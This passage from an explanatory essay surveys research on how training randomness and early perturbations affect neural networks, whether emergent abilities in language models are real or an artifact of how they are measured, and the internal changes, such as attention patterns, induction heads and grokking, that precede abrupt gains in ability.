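Suppose two copies start one millionth apart, at 0.0000005 and −0.0000005. Near zero, x³ is negligible, so each copy's distance from zero grows in proportion to eᵗ.

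| Time | First copy | Second copy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000005 | −0.0000005 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.000074 | −0.000074 | 0.00015 |
| 10 | 0.011 | −0.011 | 0.022 |
| 14 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 2.00 |

After about 14 time units, the difference between the two copies has grown from a millionth to about 1, and they settle in different minima. Better measurement hardly helps, because copies that started a thousand times closer together would take only about seven time units longer to separate.

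Elsewhere the same equation removes differences. Copies that start at 0.8 and 0.9 both approach 1, so the gap between them disappears. The loss ends at −0.25 wherever the copies start, except exactly on the ridge. Someone who can't tell which side of zero a copy starts on can therefore predict its final loss exactly but has only an even chance of predicting its final state.

### Small changes early in training

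Researchers test whether real networks pass such points by copying a partly trained network and checking whether the copies end up in the same place after further training. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then blended the copies' final weights in varying proportions, so that a half-and-half blend was the average of the two. If every blend is about as accurate as the copies, the copies lie in one connected region of low error, whereas if some blends are much worse, a barrier of higher error separates them.

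When the copies separated at the very start, the worst blends did no better than random guessing in every network except the smallest. Copies that separated later ended up in the same region.

| Network | Share of training after which copies ended in the same region |
|---|---|
| VGG-16, small photographs | 1.5% (1,000 of 63,000 updates) |
| ResNet-20, small photographs | 3% (2,000 of 63,000 updates) |
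| Inception-v3, large photographs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, large photographs | 20% |

Copies made later also have less time to move apart, which might explain the result. Frankle and colleagues tested this by training the copies of the first two networks for a full-length run after the split, and the results hardly changed.

Those copies kept receiving different batches until the end of training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, isolated the effect of a single change by giving both copies the same batches in the same order and perturbing one copy once. At the start of training, changing one weight in a ResNet-20 was enough to produce a large barrier. By 0.5% of the way through, the same perturbations had much less effect. Halfway through, a perturbation had to be about a tenth as large as the starting weights to produce a barrier. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase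 Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) found a similar early period, in which a perturbation of size 0.0000001 could lead to a substantial barrier.

A barrier could be misleading, because reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes. Blending two networks that differ only in that order would combine unrelated units and give a bad result. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, but the barriers didn't shrink. The copies' representations also differed more when the barriers were higher. A better matching method might have found an equivalence, but the evidence suggests that the copies had learned different functions.

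The training procedure affects how long networks remain sensitive. In these tests, Adam and weight decay made training less stable, while larger batches, a slower rise in the learning rate and wider, shallower networks made it more stable. Even a wide network with a slow rise in the learning rate was still sensitive at the start. The distance between copies also didn't grow exponentially the way it does near zero in the equation, so training doesn't simply follow that pattern on a larger scale.

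Two networks in the same region also do not necessarily behave alike. In *Flat oceans* (2026), copies of small digit classifiers started with the same weights and running averages from Adam, then trained on the data in different orders. Blends between the copies had stable losses and error rates, but their outputs varied more visibly.

### Language models with different seeds

*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares Pythia models trained with five seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse one model predicts tokens sampled from a second model than the second model does itself, and is zero when their predictions are identical.

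The models hardly changed until about update 16. From then until update 256 they became more alike, as all of them learned how common each token is. Between updates 256 and 2,000 they began to use the context and diverged sharply. This period ended only 1.4% of the way through the run. After that the larger models slowly became more similar again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The loss fell almost throughout, so while the models were diverging, each was fitting the data better but in its own way.

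Models trained from different seeds gave similar predictions for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of", but differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, the models differed more after training than before. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest, based on the results for larger models, that stable predictions may require a certain model size, but their largest model is tiny by current standards.

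Language models can also be sensitive to small changes in their weights well after training starts. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, trained a model with 77 million parameters for 5,000 updates, using AdamW. At update 2,000 they made a copy, perturbed its weights by a nominal 0.00001, and trained both versions on the same batches. After 200 more updates, the two models' most likely next token differed 35.7% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the longer texts they generated were identical, although their losses were nearly the same. When the perturbation was made at update 4,000 instead, the most likely token differed only 1% to 1.5% of the time, even after 1,000 more updates.

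The loss can stay almost the same because many predictions are nearly tied. If a model gives one token a probability of 31% and another 30%, moving one percentage point from the first to the second reverses their order. If one of them is the correct token, the loss changes by only about 0.03. In longer texts the effect accumulates, because one different word changes the context for everything after it.

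The perturbation at update 2,000 also changed 28 of 200 answers on a test of everyday physical knowledge, but both versions scored 56.0%. Each question has two options, so 14 answers must have gone from right to wrong and 14 from wrong to right.

The timing of the sensitive periods also varied. In three runs with different seeds, Liu and colleagues measured high sensitivity at updates 2,000, 1,500 and 3,500. Perturbing Adam's running averages had about as much effect as perturbing the weights, so a forecaster would need to know both.

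The effect was much smaller in OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion parameters that had already been trained extensively. After 1,000 more updates, its perturbed versions disagreed with the original on an average of 2.3% of tokens, and 64% of the longer texts were identical. Any of its greater size, longer training or different settings could explain this, so the small model's 35.7% is weak evidence of how sensitive a large model would be.

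### Do different networks end up alike?

Early differences might matter less if networks eventually arrived at similar representations by different routes. Simon and colleagues review many studies that found such similarity across seeds, widths and architectures. In the most striking study, Huh and colleagues (2024) compared language models with models trained on images. The better the language models were at predicting text, the more their representations resembled those of the image models, and the resemblance was greater for larger models. Huh and colleagues suggest that all these networks are approaching one shared representation of the world.

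Researchers comparing two networks have to choose a measure of similarity. They can check whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, or they can compare all the distances between inputs. Suppose one network puts "cat" 1 unit from "dog" and 2 units from "lorry", while another puts it 1 unit from "dog" and 50 units from "lorry". The nearest neighbour of "cat" is "dog" in both, so the first measure shows perfect agreement on "cat", while the second shows a large difference.

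Gröger and colleagues (2026) object that the apparent convergence depends on this choice, and Simon and colleagues accept that it does so "crucially". The evidence for one universal representation is therefore weaker than the evidence that networks represent some relationships between inputs similarly. Many measures are also unaffected by rotations, so they can't show whether two networks use the same units for the same features.

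A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues (2024), which Simon and colleagues describe, diffusion models with very different architectures produced nearly identical images when they started from the same noise.

This is less surprising given how diffusion models learn. Typically, the model sees a noisy image and has to estimate the clean one, and training penalises the squared error. The single best estimate for any noisy image is the average of the clean images it could have come from, weighted by their probability. Two networks that come close to this estimate must therefore give similar outputs, however different their weights are.

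The same argument applies to next-token prediction, where a model reaches the lowest possible loss only by predicting the true probabilities. But real models come much closer to those probabilities in some contexts than in others. Training runs differ little in what they learn about a frequent token, because it supplies thousands or millions of examples. A rare token may supply only a handful, so what a model learns about it depends more on the starting weights and on which examples came first. This probably explains much of what Fehlauer and colleagues found.

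### What averages out and what doesn't

Chance tends to average out in quantities that combine many predictions or many units, such as the loss and the average test score. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters three times, using a different seed for the starting weights and data order each time. The average scores on a set of tasks were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The sharpness and the average path through the weights can also be predictable, at least in the small networks that central flows cover. The coarse geometry should also be fairly stable if it follows from strong statistics in the data, as the circle of months does.

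Even the loss depends on chance when training is close to breaking down. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) added noise to the training text. Of four runs that differed only in their seed, two stayed stable, while in the other two the loss rose sharply and didn't recover. On the clean text, this happened with none of the 20 seeds at any model size. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) found a milder version of this contrast in Pythia models, where the kinds of text that contributed most at each stage were broadly similar across seeds, except in one anomalous run with 410 million parameters.

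Chance doesn't average out for individual weights, for the units that encode a feature, for predictions of rare tokens, or for choices between nearly tied answers. In these cases, several outcomes fit the data about equally well, so later updates tend not to reverse an early chance difference. Researchers can still estimate how often each outcome occurs, but predicting which one a single run will produce would take something close to a full simulation of that run.

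Premise 2 therefore supports a narrower conclusion than the argument needs. The large number of updates makes some properties of a network more predictable, and much of the lasting effect of chance seems to come from a small part of the training run. An ability that relies on common patterns in the data should vary little between seeds, while one that depends on a rare feature, or on which of several equally good solutions the network learns, may appear with some seeds but not others.

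## Whether abilities really appear suddenly

A language model's loss and its average score over many tests usually improve smoothly with scale. On single tasks, however, developers have seen models of one size fail completely and models of the next size do well. If abilities jump like this, extrapolating from smaller models won't work, which gives some support to the argument's fifth premise, that nobody can predict abilities without knowing the representations in detail. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether the jumps are real.

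### The original claim

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) introduced the now usual sense of "emergent" in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used the word for abilities that only larger models have, and collected dozens of examples from earlier papers. In a typical example, the score stays close to random guessing over a wide range of scales and then rises well above it. They measured scale mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run.

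| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute at which it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 8-digit numbers, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Benefiting from step-by-step reasoning on word problems in mathematics | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
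| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (Word in Context) | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Some of the jumps were very large. GPT-3's accuracy at adding three-digit numbers was 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion, according to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the dispute.

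Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating the scores of smaller models. On the Word in Context test, for example, GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. But Google's PaLM later rose above chance when it grew from 62 billion to 540 billion parameters, without the changes they had proposed.

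However, an ability doesn't always appear at the same model size. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 tasks where two larger models, LaMDA and GPT-3, did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture might explain this.

### How a measure can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps came mostly from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows:

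L = (N/c)^α

where c is a positive constant and α a negative one. The probability of getting one token right is then p = e^(−L), which also changes smoothly. But if the answer is k tokens long and earns credit only when every token is right, then

accuracy ≈ pᵏ

This treats errors on different tokens as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the approximation is good enough to reproduce the general shape of the published curves. For a ten-token answer it gives:

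| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two errors per answer but adds only about 3 percentage points to the score, while going from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points. Someone who saw only the last column would think the model had learned almost nothing for a long time and then learned the task all at once.

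A small test makes this worse. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten. On 10,000 questions it would get about ten right, which is enough to show that it has some ability.

Multiple-choice tests can produce sudden gains in a different way, because a model gets full credit as soon as it gives the right option the highest probability. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with practice, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply once their height gets close to a metre.

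Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models of four sizes, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted only completely correct answers, accuracy on the longer answers showed the familiar jump. They then rescored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers, and that accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

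They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under just two measures, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. They then created a jump on purpose, using networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. Average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but the number of images with an error below a chosen cut-off rose abruptly.

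*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* criticises the examples published so far, and its discussion section stresses that language models might still have emergent abilities. The publicity made a broader claim. In an article by Stanford HAI, a research institute, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Jumps that survive other measures

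Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They checked six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss on the right answers was already improving at model sizes where the usual score was still at chance. But they also tried scores that give partial credit on three tasks that require a written answer, and all three still showed a jump. On one of them, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, even the loss had a large kink.

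In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei added that people usually want the exact answer. For 15 + 23, an answer of 37 is closer than −2.591 but still wrong. Berti and colleagues similarly object that edit distance can treat a large numerical error as a small one. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but may need only one token corrected. They also note that Schaeffer and colleagues plotted the results of the larger tests on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% can look like steady progress.

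These objections matter if we want to know when a model becomes useful, but less if we want to know whether the model itself changed abruptly. Edit distance may be a poor measure of arithmetic, but when Schaeffer and colleagues applied it to the same answers as the exact score, they found steady changes that the exact score had missed.

A continuous measure can also make progress look smoother than it is. Schaeffer and colleagues found that jumps in LaMDA's multiple-choice scores disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options, so lower is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, show why the Brier score can mislead. Suppose each question has four options, each right equally often. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 averages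 1.5, while a model that gives every option a probability of a quarter scores 0.75. Neither model's probabilities depend on the question, so a steady fall from 1.5 to 0.75 would show only that the model had become less overconfident.

They estimate that only the largest LaMDA model beat random guessing on the four tasks in that comparison. They had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues scaled the Brier scores, so the estimate isn't conclusive.

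Other experiments provide better evidence. Berti and colleagues describe work by Gu et al. (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Learning changed abruptly with model size and the share of biographies, even when Gu et al. measured it by the loss on text outside the training set. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, concludes that the choice of measure explains some but not all reported jumps. Researchers don't yet know which of the others reflect a real change in the model's internal mechanisms.

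### A smooth curve found afterwards

Removing a jump by using a smoother measure doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the ability. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which tasks the large models had learned and had those models' answers. A forecaster would have had to choose the task and the measure in advance, extrapolate the curve to a larger model, and convert the result into a score on whole answers.

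The last step magnifies errors. If the forecaster expects a per-token accuracy of 0.93 and the true figure is 0.97, the error is only 0.04. But for a ten-token answer, the forecast is 48% and the result is 74%. For a hundred tokens, the forecast is 0.07% and the result is 4.8%, nearly 70 times as high.

When Wei wrote his reply, he had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Windows on Theory adds that we may not know how to break a multi-step reasoning task into simpler, predictable parts until a model has solved it. In that case, we could forecast the loss precisely and still not know which new tasks the next model will solve.

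### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues suspected that researchers were also wrong to plot abilities against model size. A small model trained on a lot of text can have the same loss as a large one trained on less, so they compared abilities at equal loss instead of equal size. They trained more than 30 models and tested them on 12 tasks. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, and all were trained with AdamW, using the same architecture and the same mixture of English and Chinese text.

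Models with the same loss had nearly the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and school mathematics problems in English and Chinese), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the right option. This measure is continuous, but the threshold remained.

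This explains why an ability seems to need a certain size. If the amount of data is fixed, the loss roughly follows

L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are fitted constants, with α positive this time. If the ability appears once the loss falls below a threshold η, the model needs more than

N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. As a made-up example, let L∞ be 1.8, N₀ be 100 million and α be 0.3. A threshold of 2.2 then requires about 2.1 billion parameters, and a threshold of 2.1 requires about 5.5 billion. A small error in the threshold can therefore lead to a large error in the size.

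Beyond the threshold, the scores in these experiments climbed gradually rather than jumping, but the climb still could not be predicted by extrapolating from the flat part of the curve. None of the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained, on up to 500 billion tokens each, scored far above chance on the four tasks, so they found the threshold only because they also had models that crossed it.

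A loss of 2.2 isn't a universal threshold either, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the tokenizer divides it, so we can't tell from Open-1B's final loss of 2.58 how close the model came to such a threshold. Models with equal loss can also differ in ability. Berti and colleagues cite a case in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text.

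### Training the same model hundreds of times

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers hundreds of times with different seeds. They used two tasks in which they could make the test examples harder than the training examples.

In the counting task, the model sees two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and has to write 5, 6, 7, 8, 9. Zhao and colleagues trained it on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested it on sequences of 60, with 250 random seeds at each model size. In the addition task, they trained it on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested it on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each model size. They made addition easier by having the model write the answer backwards and giving it hints that marked each digit's position.

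At many sizes, some runs produced models that handled the longer problems well, while others produced models that mostly failed, with few in between. Zhao and colleagues call this distribution bimodal because a chart of the scores has two peaks.

As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped from low to high at the size where successes began to outnumber failures. Someone who trains only one model at each size is likely to get scores near the most common ones, and so is likely to see a jump too.

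The runs also formed two groups under a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create the groups. For this measure, Zhao and colleagues took the highest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over the test. Though continuous, the measure is still sensitive to the single bad digit that makes an answer wrong.

One change with size was truly sudden. In the addition task, no run succeeded at the smallest sizes, but a separate group of successful runs appeared once the model had three layers or, in the tests of width, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes, so someone with one run per size would probably have overestimated the minimum. One-layer models also never learned to count beyond the trained length, however wide they were.

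Larger models can also do worse on average than smaller ones. As Zhao and colleagues widened the counting models, the average score fell and then rose again. The successful runs kept improving, but fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

### Two groups in language models

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost far too much, so Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 500-million-parameter model.

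| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Results of the 80 runs on MMLU |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most close to 0% |
| 10% | One group close to 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All around 25% or more |

Random guessing among four options gives 25%, so a score near zero means the model didn't answer in the required form. Much of what appeared at random was therefore the ability to take a multiple-choice test, rather than knowledge of the 57 subjects. All the runs with 1.5 billion parameters at the 10% mixture reached about 25% or more.

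The two groups also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers. In a statistical test, the probability that a distribution with a single peak would look this divided by chance was below 0.001. The ordinary training loss had a single smooth peak across the 80 runs, so a developer watching only that loss would have had no sign that the models were so different.

In a third experiment, small transformers learned to turn English statements into questions. The training examples fitted two rules, moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main auxiliary to the front. The test used sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", for which only the second rule gives a grammatical question. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule more consistently, but the random seed still affected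 which rule they learned.

These results are limited to small models and artificial tasks, apart from the Qwen models, which were only partly random at the start. Zhao and colleagues couldn't show that complete training runs of large models divide in the same way. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) provides partial evidence from ten complete runs at each of five sizes of Pythia. Abilities again appeared abruptly and at random as the models learned particular patterns of attention, but the largest model had only 410 million parameters.

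Larger models trained with different seeds have similar average scores, but such divisions could still exist. An average over many tasks could stay almost the same even if each run succeeded at different tasks.

### Why one run per size misleads

A gradual rise in the chance that a training run succeeds can look like a sudden jump. Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful one scores 90%, and the chance of success rises by 20 percentage points each time the model doubles in size. Three developers each train one model at each size.

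| Relative size | Chance of success | Average of many runs | Most common score | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |
| 8 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Developer A would report that the ability appears at size 8, and developer B would report size 2. Developer C would see it appear, vanish and return. All three use the same training method, and the average over many runs rises by 17 points at every step.

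In this example, a developer has a 54% chance of seeing one clean jump, though not always at the same model size. There is a 39% chance that some larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. Using the same seed number at every size doesn't help, because it produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes.

Averaging across models can also hide sudden improvements. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) studied thousands of models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of 12 tests. Those models differed in their data and training as well as their size. If each family of models improved suddenly but at a different size, the combined curve could still be smooth.

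### Sudden, random and unpredictable

A jump in an all-or-nothing score is weak evidence of a jump in the model, as Schaeffer and colleagues argued. But some jumps remain under other measures, and a smooth curve drawn afterwards doesn't show that anyone could have foreseen them, as Wei and colleagues pointed out. Both groups mostly relied on single runs, so they couldn't separate the effect of model size from the effect of chance.

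An ability is sudden if a small increase in scale or training produces a large change in some measure of it. It is random if it differs between runs that differ only in their seed. It is unpredictable if nobody can forecast it from what they know before the run. These properties can occur separately:

| What changes with size | Sudden? | Random? | Predictable from smaller runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
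| Exact score on ten-token answers, with steady progress per token | Yes | No | Yes, if the forecast of accuracy per token is precise enough |
| Result of one run when success and failure are both likely | Often | Yes | Only the odds |
| Share of runs that succeed, above the minimum capacity | No | No | Possibly, with enough runs at each size |
| First size at which any run can succeed | Yes | No | Not from scores alone, because every smaller run fails |

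The last row is the closest to what Wei and colleagues originally meant. Even so, developers may get some warning before a typical run succeeds. If 5% of runs at some small size learn a task, 50 runs have a 92% chance of including at least one success. That success would show that the training method can produce the ability at that size, even though a single run would fail 95% of the time.

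## What changes inside a network when an ability appears

An ability can also appear abruptly within a single training run, although each update changes the weights only slightly. In several cases, researchers have found changes inside the network that began long before the test score rose.

### Three bits out of sixteen

Sparse parity is the simplest case. Each input is a list of 16 random bits, written as +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of three of them, say the second, seventh and eleventh. The network is trained on inputs and answers only, so it has to learn which of the 560 possible sets of three bits determines the answer.

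A nearly correct set does no better than a completely wrong one, so someone testing one set after another would get no hint of being close. Multiplying the second, seventh and twelfth bits gives the right answer exactly half the time, because the twelfth bit agrees with the eleventh half the time. The other 558 wrong sets are also right exactly half the time, as is any single bit or pair.

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained many kinds of network on such tasks. The error usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. In a million runs, none finished much sooner than the typical one, whereas with a random search some would have finished early by luck. How long a run took also depended mostly on the starting weights and very little on the random batches.

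The gradient contains a faint signal from the start. In an example adapted from the paper, a hidden unit adds the 16 bits and a constant of 0.5, so it is active whenever at least eight bits are +1. Training favours outputs with the same sign as the answer. The gradient for each weight is then minus the average of (answer × that weight's bit), with inactive cases counting as zero.

Multiplying the answer by a relevant bit gives the product of the other two relevant bits, because the bit's square is 1. Multiplying the answer by an irrelevant bit gives a product of four different bits. Whether the unit is active depends slightly on products of two bits and even less on products of four. The gradients are about 0.0065 for the three relevant weights and −0.0015 for the other thirteen, so gradient descent lowers the relevant weights more than four times as fast as it raises the others.

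With batches of 128 examples, the noise in each gradient is about ten times as large as the stronger signal. Averaging over about 110 batches shrinks the noise to the size of the signal. Meanwhile the relevant weights slowly separate from the rest, but the network's answers are still no better than guesses. Barak and colleagues tracked this progress by measuring the largest change in any weight since the start of training, which grew steadily while the error stayed flat.

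They also proved that a plateau must occur in a simplified network that multiplies several weighted sums together. Each relevant weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of the others, much as the layers of a deep linear network speed each other up. For three or more relevant bits, the share of training time that passes before the error drops below 49% approaches 100% as the inputs get longer.

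### Learning where to look

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani and colleagues, looks for a similar obstacle in language models. They tested Pythia models with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. In their main task, the model is given a string that ends in 9, then the same string without its last token, and must supply the 9. For each run, they looked for the first saved checkpoint that gave the right token the highest probability.

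All ten runs solved the task at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, but at smaller sizes some seeds never did. Larger models also solved it earlier on average, though the time varied widely between seeds. The probability of the right token stayed very low and then jumped between consecutive checkpoints, which were 1,000 updates apart for most of the run. Since this probability is a continuous measure, all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the jump.

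Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each with its own attention pattern. Baherwani and colleagues took the last checkpoint that failed the task and replaced the attention patterns in some of its heads with those from the first checkpoint that succeeded, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Replacing the patterns in 16 heads recovered most of the performance gain between the two checkpoints. The earlier model could therefore already do most of what the task required, but it was attending to the wrong tokens.

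Two of these heads, both needed for the task, had patterns that are easy to interpret. One attended to the previous token, and the other to the token that should come next in the repeated string. Similar jumps appeared when models had to complete a repeated word, continue a numbered list, or work out from a sentence about John and Mary who received something.

Baherwani and colleagues chose the 16 heads by testing every head on the same example, and they compared neighbouring checkpoints. The transplant therefore shows what the model lacked just before the jump, not everything it had to learn. On different examples of the copying task, the sets of important heads in the largest model overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance.

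To find out why useful attention patterns take so long to appear, researchers trained small transformers on a synthetic task. The model reads 16 random bits and predicts 16 more, each of which is the parity of three of the first 16, so it has 16 sparse parity problems to solve at once. The loss fell in steps as the model solved one output bit after another, in an order that depended on the seed. At one step the researchers examined closely, two heads switched at the same time from spreading their attention almost evenly to concentrating on the right bits.

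Raising the attention scores for the right bits made the model learn the task smoothly and almost immediately, even when each output depended on eight bits. In that case, a model with raised scores finished learning in under 1,000 updates, while one without them made almost no progress in 10,000. So the difficulty is in finding the bits rather than in combining them. This also fits the finding that patterns of medium density were the hardest to learn, because there are 12,870 ways to choose eight bits out of 16 but only 16 ways to choose one or fifteen.

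Longer inputs have a similar effect. In a second synthetic task, each value depends on three neighbouring values in the previous row. With rows of 512 values, no model made progress in 10,000 updates. When the researchers directed the attention to the relevant neighbours, the plateau lasted only about 100 updates, whatever the length of the row.

The architecture matters too. More attention heads helped on both tasks, perhaps because each head is another chance to find the pattern. A network called MLP-Mixer, which mixes positions in one fixed, learned way instead of using attention, learned the parity task about ten times faster than a transformer but did worse on the task with neighbouring values. These are simple tasks, so we don't know whether more complex abilities in large models depend on attention in the same way.

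### Induction heads

The two heads in the repetition task resemble a mechanism that Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later "Mrs" again. A head in an early layer copies information from each token into the next, so the representation of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer, called the induction head, can use that record to find "Dursley" and raise its probability as the next token. Neither head helps much with copying on its own.

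In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at using context. The loss on the 500th token of a text went from less than 0.15 below the loss on the 50th to about 0.4 below it. The change also produced a small bump in the overall loss curve.

It also made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing the repeated name "Dursleys", but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

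Olsson and colleagues then altered the architecture so that a single head could use the previous token when looking for a match. With this change, one-layer models acquired the ability and deeper models did so earlier. This supports the idea that the delay comes from having to combine two parts. The evidence that induction heads account for most learning from context is strong in small models without feed-forward layers, but only correlational in large ones.

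Later work made the timing partly predictable. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the update at which induction heads start to form:

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

B is the number of passages in a batch, and C is the number of tokens in a passage. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates for batches of 16 and about 780 for batches of 512. Model size made no significant difference across the range from 50 million to 7 billion parameters.

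Pythia was trained on batches of 1,024 passages of 2,048 tokens each, for which the formula predicts about 390 updates, or 0.8 billion tokens. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found no induction heads in five Pythia runs at 1.07 billion tokens, but clear ones at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. The formula's estimate is somewhat early for these runs, but it has the right order of magnitude.

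Aoyama and colleagues also varied how repetitive the training text was. When 10% of the tokens repeated an earlier token, induction heads formed if the repeated token was followed by the same token as before at least 30% of the time, but not if this happened only 10% or 20% of the time. Someone who knew the data and the training settings could therefore have roughly forecast whether and when the heads would form.

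### Grokking

Sometimes a network fits its training examples early but does badly on new ones until much later, when it suddenly improves. This is called grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 is 37. They trained it with AdamW on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, using all of them at every update. It soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low until about update 10,000.

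They then worked out that the finished network adds by placing the numbers on a circle and adding their angles, so that going once round the circle subtracts 113. It does this on five circles at once, each with the numbers in a different order, and the right answer is the one that fits all five.

Knowing this, Nanda and colleagues could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how well the network did with only the five circles, and how much worse it did without them on the training pairs.

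| Updates | Inside the network | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and doesn't use the circles | High |
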